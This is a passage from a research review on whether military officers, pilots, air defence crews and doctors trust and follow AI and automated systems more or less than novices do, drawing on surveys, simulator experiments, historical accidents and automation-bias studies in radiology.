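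Officers can use their military knowledge to judge a system's recommendation when they see the source data behind it. In a hypothetical case, a system recommends a house as a target. An officer who sees only the recommendation has nothing to judge except the system. An officer who also sees an intercepted call, a vehicle's movements and a photograph can ask whether a commander would behave that way, and it then matters less whether a person or a program put the items together. An explanation of how the algorithm learned would require AI knowledge instead, and an officer might find it much less useful.

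There are two reasons for caution. According to the same reader, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added the source data. If so, the effect comes from comparing two separate experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed. The aversion could also disappear in two ways. Approval of AI-backed strikes may rise to the level of human-backed ones, which would lead to more strikes, or approval of human-backed strikes may fall once people see how weak the evidence is, which would lead to fewer.

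More information can also make people agree with a system without helping them spot its mistakes. A program that picks the wrong house will usually have some data pointing to that house, and will display it. To test whether source data improves calibration, the researchers would need to include some scenarios in which the data exposes an error, and count how many of those errors participants catch.

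All the participants belonged to the military, so the experiment cannot compare people who know about war with people who don't. According to the reader's comment on Schneier's post, approval of strikes was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. Technological literacy was associated with how certain people were of their decisions. This is a second-hand summary, but it suggests that politics and anger influenced approval within this military group. Neither is a form of expertise, and a study that recorded only years of service would miss them.

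### Which systems senior officers trust

In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges directly about trust. Most were between 36 and 55, and many had served for decades. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Nine features of the descriptions varied randomly and independently, a method called a conjoint experiment, so Lushenko could estimate each one's average effect on trust.

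The table shows the main effects. Lushenko rescaled trust to run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the results on the original five-point scale.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust (0 to 1) | Change on the 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 | −0.4 |
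| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Civilian deaths mattered almost three times as much as precision, partly because the descriptions ranged from almost no deaths to a massacre, but only from moderate to maximum precision. Precision would probably have had a larger effect if its range had been wider.

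The officers trusted systems that shared control with a person more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. They were especially wary of full autonomy in strikes. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable. The officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China, Russia or an ally had also adopted it.

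Lushenko also showed the officers one description twice, before and after the others, and 87% of the answers matched. This suggests that the officers were not answering carelessly, even though random combinations produced some strange systems, such as one that relayed communications and caused civilian casualties.

The ratings do not quite measure trust as an expectation of good performance, because the officers had already read how many civilians had died and how much the system had helped. A low score for a system that killed hundreds of people may express disapproval of the outcome. Regulation also gives little reason to expect better performance, since an international agreement doesn't make a particular machine more accurate. Lushenko suggests that regulation may spread responsibility when something goes wrong, and officers who could lose their command over a bad decision have reason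 to care about that.

In *Trust but Verify*, an earlier account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko stresses that officers can be sceptical of working alongside AI and do not trust it automatically. The average responses were less sceptical than that description suggests. For features that made no difference, trust averaged around 0.65 (3.6 out of 5), slightly above neutral. Even at the highest level of civilian deaths, it averaged 0.47 (2.9 out of 5).

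Rank had only a limited association with trust, which Lushenko attributes to a strong shared professional culture among senior officers. However, the range of ranks at a war college is narrow and everyone there has had a successful career, so the result is weak evidence about whether a colonel and a private would trust the same system.

The public shares some of the officers' preferences. Lushenko cites research in which greater accuracy and less machine control also raised public support for military AI, and a person needs no military education to prefer a precise weapon to an imprecise one. However, the level of regulation mattered to the officers but made no difference to support in the public surveys that Lushenko cites. Although these were different surveys with different questions, professional knowledge could plausibly explain the difference, because officers learn the laws of war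 and may have to answer for breaking them.

### One faulty drone among four

The officers in Lushenko's study responded to written descriptions, whereas Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues had fighter pilots watch machines succeed and fail. In earlier laboratory studies, an unreliable component had lowered people's trust in reliable ones beside it, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. Lyons's team wanted to know whether this would also happen with real operators and a realistic task.

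Dolan (2024) describes the experiment in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen current and retired pilots, with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, flew six missions in a cockpit simulator, each with four drones. They had to watch the drones for errors, report anything unusual and choose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable.

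The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, but monitoring it increased their workload. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. Lyons and colleagues also gave some drones different names and apparent capabilities, in case this helped the pilots tell them apart, but it had no clear effect.

Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that others need to repeat the study. With 13 people, a simple before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. The study could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect.

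The experiment had no novice group, either. The pilots had more flying experience than the participants in earlier studies, but they also had a more realistic task and explicit instructions to look for errors in each drone. Any of these differences could explain why they judged the drones separately, and students in the same simulator might have done the same.

Judging each drone separately makes sense if one has a damaged sensor, but if all four run the same software, an error by one may reveal a fault in all of them. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10% chance of a bug in the shared software. With the bug, each drone goes wrong on half of its flights, and without it on 5%. At first, the chance that a given drone will go wrong is about 10%. Once one drone has gone wrong, the chance that the software has the bug rises to 53% and the chance that another drone will go wrong rises to 29%, so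 the pilot should trust the others considerably less.

The pull-down effect would then be good calibration, and the pilots' selective trust would be a mistake. Knowing how to fly a fighter helps a pilot notice that a drone is behaving strangely. To judge whether the drones around it share the fault, the pilot also needs to know that copies of a model tend to make the same errors, which requires some AI knowledge or a briefing from someone who has it.

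### Less trust or more selective trust

These results could come from experts who give less weight to all machine advice, good or bad, or from experts who accept good advice and reject bad. The two are easy to confuse in a study that uses only one adviser, because how much a selective expert relies on advice depends on how good it is.

Suppose three people each receive 100 pieces of advice that contradict their first answer. A layperson follows 40% of the advice and a stubborn expert follows 15%, whether or not it is correct. A selective expert follows 60% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice.

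| Advice that is correct | Followed by the layperson | Followed by the stubborn expert | Followed by the selective expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 50% | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| 20% | 40 | 15 | 20 |

A selective expert relies on advice more than a layperson does when the adviser is good, but relies on it less, and so looks distrustful, when the adviser is no better than a coin toss. The aircraft experiments and the Australian simulation both used advice that was wrong about half the time, so even an ideally selective expert would look reluctant in them.

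Of the studies of professionals, only the one by Logg and colleagues compared them with members of the public. Its professionals seem closer to the stubborn expert, because they gave little weight to advice that was reasonable when they received it, regardless of its source. The Israeli personnel, the war college officers and the fighter pilots seem more selective. Their trust or approval varied with the source, the stakes, the evidence they were shown or the performance of a particular drone. But those studies had no civilian group, so they cannot show that expertise made the participants selective.

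The type of task may explain the difference better than the type of expert. The security professionals had already made a forecast and the Australian cadets could see the stranger for themselves, so both groups had their own answer and largely kept to it. The war college officers were rating machines they would never operate, and a fighter pilot cannot fly four drones by hand. People in that position have to choose which machine or source to believe, and confidence in their own answer matters less. The Israeli experiment falls between these cases because source data gave participants some means of forming their own view, and with it they stopped treating the AI differently from a human analyst.

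On this reading, the Twente result is compatible with the stubbornness of security professionals. Biester's participants read about a military system and rated it, but did no task that required a judgement of their own. Military knowledge could raise trust under those conditions and still lower reliance among people who are asked to give up a judgement they have already made.

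## What experience with fielded military systems shows

Pilots, strike controllers and missile crews have worked with automated systems for decades, often where a mistake could kill them or their colleagues. Their experience shows how trust changes once people have seen what a system does, which a single questionnaire cannot measure. But most of these systems follow fixed rules instead of learning from data, and most users had little say in whether to adopt them, so the lessons may only partly apply to AI.

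### A system that takes the controls

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their bearings or passed out in a hard turn. On the US Air Force's F-16s, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when such a crash is imminent, levels the wings, pulls up sharply and hands control back. Air Force Reserve Command describes a pilot who passed out in a turn and woke to hear the instructor say "recover". By then Auto-GCAS had taken control. An unconscious pilot can't weigh advice, so relying on this system means leaving it switched on, and pilots are free to switch it off.

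The air force had been developing the system since at least 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted it, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators. It reached the F-16 fleet only in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The pilots knew a great deal about flying, and their objection was reasonable, because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and a computer that pulls up too early can ruin an attack.

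*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how Auto-GCAS was designed. Earlier systems gave false alarms, and they only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who had passed out. The designers of Auto-GCAS set three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. To apply the second rule, they had pilots fly towards the ground in various conditions, pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rate their anxiety.

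Suppose pilots typically pull up 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. The system has to act within those 1.5 seconds, because acting earlier would annoy the pilots and acting later would fail to save them. The engineers call this interval the nuisance budget.

Lyons and his colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had extensive experience with the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen how reliable it was in tests, and its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. A pair of arrowheads on the pilot's display moved together as the system prepared to act, so its interventions didn't surprise them. The manoeuvre it performed was also the one pilots learn in training.

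Domain knowledge seems to have both lowered and raised trust. Pilots knew enough about low flying to reject a system that would interrupt them, but also enough to recognise a well-timed recovery. All 15 were experts, so the interviews can't show whether people who knew less about flying would have trusted the system less. Test pilots also work closely with engineers. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the project, credit part of its success to how well the two groups' cultures fitted together. Pilots in ordinary squadrons had no such connection with the people who built the system.

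### Trust after the system entered service

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year. They concluded that pilots generally liked Auto-GCAS and trusted it appropriately. Pilots kept a healthy scepticism, and their trust grew as the system performed reliably and saved lives. The researchers were surprised that pilots said the system's interventions had not harmed its reputation.

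Most pilots will never need the system to rescue them, so they must learn about its successes mainly from other people. ASASI's presentation lists four confirmed saves and includes publicity among the things that built trust. But pilots experience false alarms directly, which may be why avoiding them mattered so much to the test pilots, even though the system exists to prevent crashes.

When the system went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware. They were right to go on trusting the software if a sensor really had failed, but not if they were excusing a software fault. Pilots can't tell which is the case from flying experience alone, because they also need to know how this particular system works.

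Pilots who thought the system was more useful also tended to use it more. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots and found that this relationship was strong. Pilots who found the system easy to use also tended to think it more useful, though that link was weaker. The survey can't show whether thinking the system useful led pilots to use it, since pilots who leave it on also have more chances to find it useful.

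Trusting the system too much is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who expected a rescue would fly more aggressively, and Ho and colleagues found that the arrowheads could change how pilots flew. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) cites research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes similarly drove faster and closer to the car in front. If Auto-GCAS prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to cancel its benefit. But a pilot who judges accurately how good the system is can still use it badly.

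How experienced pilots compare with novices is less clear. In a questionnaire answered by 214 US Army helicopter pilots, the more experienced ones were more likely to report safety concerns about cockpit automation, by 8 percentage points on one question and 12 on another. Lushenko found a similar difference in a survey about hypothetical technology. Nearly 500 cadets training at American universities to become officers took it in November 2023, a month after the war college officers. According to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often.

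Both comparisons are evidence against the idea that people who know more about warfare or flying trust machines more. However, experienced people are also older and may have trained with less automation, so the difference could be generational.

### Strike controllers and armed drones

Ground troops who need an air strike depend on a joint terminal attack controller, who directs the aircraft, and sometimes on a joint fires observer, who supplies information about the target. In 2014 and early 2015, two political scientists surveyed about 450 American controllers and observers about whether they preferred crewed aircraft or armed drones. Macdonald and Schneider (2018) describe the survey and defend it against its critics in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*.

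Respondents most strongly preferred crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. Almost 90% chose one in that case, according to a passage quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes a figure of 63% for when both the aircrew and the troops were in serious danger.

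Macdonald and Schneider use "confidence" to mean the belief that a drone can do the job, and "trust" to mean willingness to use one. Their "confidence" is therefore close to what most researchers call trust, and their "trust" is an intention to rely on the drone.

The survey also asked about experience, and none of the answers had a statistically significant relationship with preference:

- Controllers and observers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan had much the same preferences as those who had not.
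- Having directed an armed drone in combat made no significant difference.
- On average, drones made up 20% of the aircraft that respondents had directed. Those with a higher share were slightly more favourable to drones (p = 0.31).
- Respondents who had more contact than average with drone crews, in person or by phone, were about twice as likely to prefer drones, and about twice as likely to have no preference (p = 0.11).

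Combat service is a rough measure of domain knowledge, while directing drones gives people knowledge of the particular aircraft. The survey therefore provides no evidence that domain knowledge makes people more willing to use drones, and weak evidence that familiarity with drones and their crews does. The link with familiarity could also be a selection effect, because special operations controllers used drones most and the survey did not identify which respondents they were.

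Askonas and Howard, the second of whom had directed air strikes in Iraq, think most respondents had too little experience with drones. The Marines, for example, had no armed drones of their own to train with. Askonas and Howard also point out that American drones hit American troops in only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft.

Crewed aircraft carried out many more strikes, which weakens that comparison, as they partly acknowledge. In the later campaign against Islamic State, drones accounted for 7% of air force strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. If drones had a similar share in the earlier wars, about two of the 25 incidents would be expected to involve them. Only one did, but a single incident is far too few to show that drones were safer.

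Anderson and colleagues, whose team included senior drone pilots, compare the survey with what controllers did in combat. During the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were so close to friendly troops that the ground commander had to accept the risk explicitly. Some landed within 25 metres of the troops. In Manbij in Syria, drones carried out about 40% of all coalition strikes. If trust means willingness to use a drone, these controllers trusted drones in the situation that had put off almost 90% of respondents.

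The strike figures don't depend on the opinions of drone pilots, who have an interest in defending their reputation. But the figures don't show what controllers would have preferred. A controller under fire uses whatever is overhead, and the small warhead of a drone's Hellfire missile suits street fighting better than a 500-pound bomb. Much of this fighting also took place after the survey ended, so opinions may have changed. Controllers most likely chose according to the job and the weapon, and a general question about crewed and uncrewed aircraft probably missed much of this.

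The controllers' preference for crewed aircraft was partly rational for another reason. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, notes that drone pilots had sharp video of one spot but little sense of what surrounded it. A controller who knew this had good reason to want a crewed aircraft overhead when friend and foe were close together. CNAS regards the limited view as an engineering problem that better drones could solve. If so, the preference should fade as the equipment improves.

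The drones also had human pilots. Anderson and colleagues argue that a controller talking to a Reaper crew by radio is working with people, just as they would be with a fighter pilot. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about trust in machines that make recommendations or decisions themselves.

### Two air defence accidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire with little human involvement. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an automated error, which crews were less likely to catch because they usually left the system on its automatic settings.

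In the first accident, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and thought they were under attack. The British inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The training had covered general threats more than the ones they would meet in Iraq, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry also blamed the software's very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and faults in procedures and probably in the Tornado's identification equipment.

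The crew therefore knew air defence, but apparently did not know how easily their system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, has likewise blamed both uncritical trust in its automation and training that relied too much on routine drills.

A hypothetical example shows why the missing knowledge mattered. Suppose 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery during a campaign, and the system mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a missile. The enemy fires one missile, which the system detects. Four of the crew's five alarms will be false, even though the system classifies 99.9% of aircraft correctly. To work this out, the crew needs to know the system's false alarm rate and how many missiles the enemy is likely to fire, and knowledge of warfare supplies only the second number.

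The opposite error occurred on 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

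That account simplifies what happened. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a code of the kind airliners use, but the crew had to identify it. Some crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code. They misread or misreported correct data, which is different from understanding a correct recommendation and rejecting it.

The crew were air defence specialists, and what they knew about the region made an attack seem likely. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. They knew that Iran had F-14 fighters at the airport the airliner had just left, and that an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, the Stark, a year earlier and killed 37 sailors. US Navy investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. They blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to make the data fit the attack the crew expected.

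Knowing the equipment better might have helped the crew. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, because an operator had left the identification equipment set to that area. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings during the battle. A crew who had practised dealing with these weaknesses would have had more reason to check the two most important reports.

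Both crews may look worse in hindsight than they were. If the object heading for the Patriot battery had been a missile, trusting the system just as quickly would have saved the crew's lives, and nobody would have held an inquiry. We also can't learn from accidents how often crews trusted a correct alarm or overruled a false one. The two cases can show how experts make mistakes with a machine, but not whether they do so more or less often than other people would.

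### Knowledge of the particular system

Both crews needed system-specific knowledge, meaning an understanding of what one particular system does, when it fails and how its displays can mislead. This differs from domain knowledge, because an excellent air defence officer may never have learned what Patriot tends to confuse with a missile. It also differs from AI knowledge. Neither system depended on machine learning, so a course on it would have been of little use to either crew.

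Christianson and colleagues describe a civilian case, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max in 2018 and 2019. In each, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull it up. Boeing had added the software to make the new model fly like the old one, so that pilots would need little extra training. Before the first crash, Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual, so the pilots, though qualified to fly airliners, did not know it existed. By the second crash, pilots had received instructions for dealing with the fault, but the crew still lost control, so knowing about a fault is not always enough to recover from it.

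People don't reliably learn how a system fails by using it, either. A Patriot crew could operate its system for years without seeing it mistake an aircraft for a missile. In research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Auto-GCAS test pilots had an unusual advantage because they could repeatedly fly towards the ground and watch what the system did.

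The distinction also matters for the Twente result, because Biester's participants knew the system only from a written description and had to judge it by what they already believed about armed forces and AI. An officer who has seen a tool's error record has better evidence, so general military knowledge might matter less for the officer's trust in the tool and more for spotting its mistakes. The F-16 pilots' experience fits this idea, but none of these studies measured all three kinds of knowledge in the same people.

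### AI tools now in service

System-specific knowledge may be harder to acquire for AI tools than for older automation. A crew can learn that a rule-based system confuses aircraft on a certain flight path with missiles, and that fault will stay the same until someone changes the rule. An image-recognition model may fail on pictures that look ordinary to a person. Retraining it can remove some faults and introduce others, so what users learned about an earlier version may no longer be true.

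Very little research examines people who use such tools in real operations. Kahn and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that evidence on how militaries interact with AI remains limited, even though American forces were using Maven extensively in the war with Iran. Their evidence on Maven's performance covers speed and staffing. Using Maven, 20 people in an American army corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This shows that the corps relied on the tool, but not whether its staff trusted it or noticed when it was wrong.

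Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searches databases for suspected combatants, shows how hard it is to infer trust from use. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to check each target it proposed, which would make automation bias a clear risk. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably incorrect, and attribute how Israel used the system to the level of certainty that commanders were willing to accept before a strike. If they are right, an operator who approved a doubtful target may have been following the rules of engagement, whether or not the operator trusted the software.

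## Doctors and other civilian professionals

Researchers can study expertise more easily in medicine than in war. A radiologist's training and years of practice are on record, and a scan usually has an accepted reading against which to judge both the doctor and the software. Several experiments have therefore given the same advice, some of it wrong, to doctors with different levels of domain knowledge. The older experiments used simulated AI systems or models that are now outdated. Their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current tools, but doctors may still respond to wrong advice in much the same way.

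### Radiologists' opinion of AI and their use of it

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. For each X-ray, participants rated how far they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again.

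On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by source. Radiologists were also better at telling good advice from bad. They rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower.

The radiologists' lower opinion of AI had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Both groups were about as accurate when the advice supposedly came from an AI as when it supposedly came from a colleague. From the ratings alone, one would have expected radiologists to follow the AI less.

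Expertise made a difference to reliance, but not by making radiologists avoid AI. The published figures imply these approximate rates of acceptance:

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 62% |

In the study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists were more selective than other physicians about which advice they accepted. They were about 40 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice, compared with 13 points for the other physicians, although they still accepted half of the wrong advice. Diagnostic accuracy does not reveal this difference, because it was 40 points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice among radiologists and 38 points higher among the other physicians.

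None of self-rated AI knowledge, attitude to AI or years of practice predicted which members of either group would follow wrong advice. Each person received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The comparison between specialties is more reliable because it averages over more than a hundred people on each side, so the study doesn't justify concluding that only domain knowledge matters.

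*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, also found that trust did not always match reliance. Participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

### Wrong suggestions at different levels of experience

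In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Eleven were inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and 5 very experienced. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. All the radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

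| Experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

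Experience therefore matters more to overall accuracy when the system fails more often. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, these figures give an average accuracy of 71% for the very experienced group and 62% for the inexperienced group. If only 5% were wrong and people responded in the same way, the averages would be 80% and 77%. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy might then decide it no longer needed experienced staff, even though they would still catch more of the system's mistakes.

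The drop in accuracy overstates how much the suggestions misled the radiologists, because they did not also read the mammograms without help. If the inexperienced group could get 50% right alone, correct suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 30. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures to real clinics, since the AI was simulated and was wrong so often.

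In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

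The very experienced readers may have resisted the AI's suggestions better than those in the mammography study because their task was simpler. They only had to look for one kind of abnormality, while mammography readers had to choose the exact category, so a small shift towards the AI's suggestion could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The mammography study also began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have made the system seem more reliable than it was. Both studies had very few experts, so the true difference could be smaller than it looks.

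People can recognise something correctly and still make a bad decision about it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, with misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. The estimates did not significantly affect how accurately the residents classified the images, but they significantly worsened decisions about what to do next. Residents still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly despite a misleading estimate. An officer might similarly identify a vehicle correctly but accept a bad recommendation about how to respond to it.

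### Who gains accuracy from AI assistance

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found no good evidence that either experts or novices gain more from AI. Experts might gain more if they resist wrong advice better, while novices might gain more because they have more to learn from correct advice. Yu and colleagues analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without predictions from a real AI model. The radiologists gave a probability for each of 15 possible findings. Error was the distance between this probability and the accepted one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

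AI reduced the error of some radiologists by up to 1.4 points and increased that of others by up to 1.3. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and experience with AI tools each failed to predict who would benefit. When Yu and colleagues combined all three to predict which radiologists would gain more, the two resulting groups improved by 0.07 and 0.09 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a modest difference remains possible. They also measured AI experience only by whether a radiologist had used such tools, which is weak evidence of what the radiologist understood.

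Radiologists' skill without AI did not predict how much they benefited from it either, although a simpler analysis would have suggested that it did. Suppose two radiologists both usually have an average error of 10 points, with or without AI. Reading one set of X-rays without AI, the first is unlucky and has an average error of 12, while the second is lucky and has an error of 8. When they read the same X-rays with AI, both score their usual 10. The first seems to have improved by 2 points and the second to have worsened by 2, so the AI appears to help the reader who seemed weaker.

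Yu and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring skill on one set of X-rays and benefit on another. When they used the same X-rays for both, they found a strong but false relationship. An army that made the same mistake could easily conclude that a targeting tool helps its weakest analysts most.

The AI's accuracy did predict benefit. Predictions within 20 points of the accepted probability reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, whereas predictions more than 80 points off increased it by nearly 17. One very bad prediction therefore offset the benefit of about 25 good ones. Very bad predictions were rare, but the radiologists clearly had trouble spotting them even after training that included examples of the model's predictions.

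These results are compatible with experts resisting wrong advice better than novices do. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. A novice is right 70% of the time alone, 80% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. An expert is right 85% of the time alone, 92% with correct advice and 72% with wrong advice. With the AI, the novice averages 75% and the expert 90%, so both gain 5 points. The expert loses much less from wrong advice but also gains less from correct advice.

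In Yu and colleagues' data, radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), which combined the results of many studies, similarly found that junior clinicians performed worse than senior ones when both used AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a review of a three-dimensional form of mammography, AI did not significantly improve the accuracy of either junior or senior radiologists.

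### Knowledge as a cause of trust and reliance

In the medical studies, the experts also differed from the novices in age, career and many other ways. The insect experiment by Nourani and colleagues has the same weakness, but it tracked how trust changed over time. Among the 111 participants with usable data, novices reported more trust at the end than people with entomology training. Novices also substantially overestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the order in which they saw its errors.

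Of the 28 trained participants who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust started high and was lower later, which was appropriate because the labels got worse. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only 8 said their trust rose when the labels improved. Another 11 said they never trusted the system, and 5 said their trust fell even as the system got better. One participant noticed the improvement but had already decided that the early mistakes were "too scandalous".

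In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) had people who were not financial experts use an AI assistant to choose investments in a simulated market where individuals lend money to each other. Only some participants had access to knowledge that experts had identified as useful for judging loans. Those with this knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but their investments did no better overall.

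Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Each of the 60 participants saw the domain knowledge on a separate display, saw it as part of the assistant, or did not have it. The thesis also reports less reliance on wrong advice, but it finds better performance and only a limited effect on opinions of the AI. The two accounts may use different measures or comparisons. Both report the result for wrong advice, so it deserves more confidence than the results for trust and performance.

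This is the best evidence here that domain knowledge causes people to follow wrong advice less often. It counts against a simple reading of the Twente result, because supplying domain knowledge lowered trust in one account and hardly changed it in the other. However, the participants had the knowledge in front of them and did not need to learn or remember it. An officer who has spent years learning about war may also have gained confidence and loyalty to the institution, which being shown facts about loans would not provide.

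Another experiment found the combination that could reconcile the Twente result with the stubbornness of national security professionals. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019), Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, several of them from the US Army Research Laboratory, had 529 people play a game with two simulated diners. The three split each restaurant bill equally, and in every round the player chose a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive dish was the better choice for the player in any one round, but choosing it could lead the others to do the same. An AI adviser recommended a dish whenever the player asked.

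People who said beforehand that they were familiar with this kind of game reported more trust in the adviser afterwards, but followed its advice less. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that they relied on it more. The positive link between familiarity and trust could partly reflect a habit of choosing high numbers, since both were self-ratings, but that habit does not explain why the same people followed less advice. Knowing about a puzzle from game theory is very different from knowing about war, but the experiment shows that people can report more trust in an adviser and still rely on it less.

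Rejecting more advice is useful only if the rejected advice is bad. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which too much disagreement with an algorithm made professional loan evaluators' decisions worse. The evaluators improved on the algorithm mainly by overruling it when its own signals contradicted each other. This requires some understanding of both lending and the algorithm's output, though not necessarily of how machine learning works.

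### Professionals who use language models

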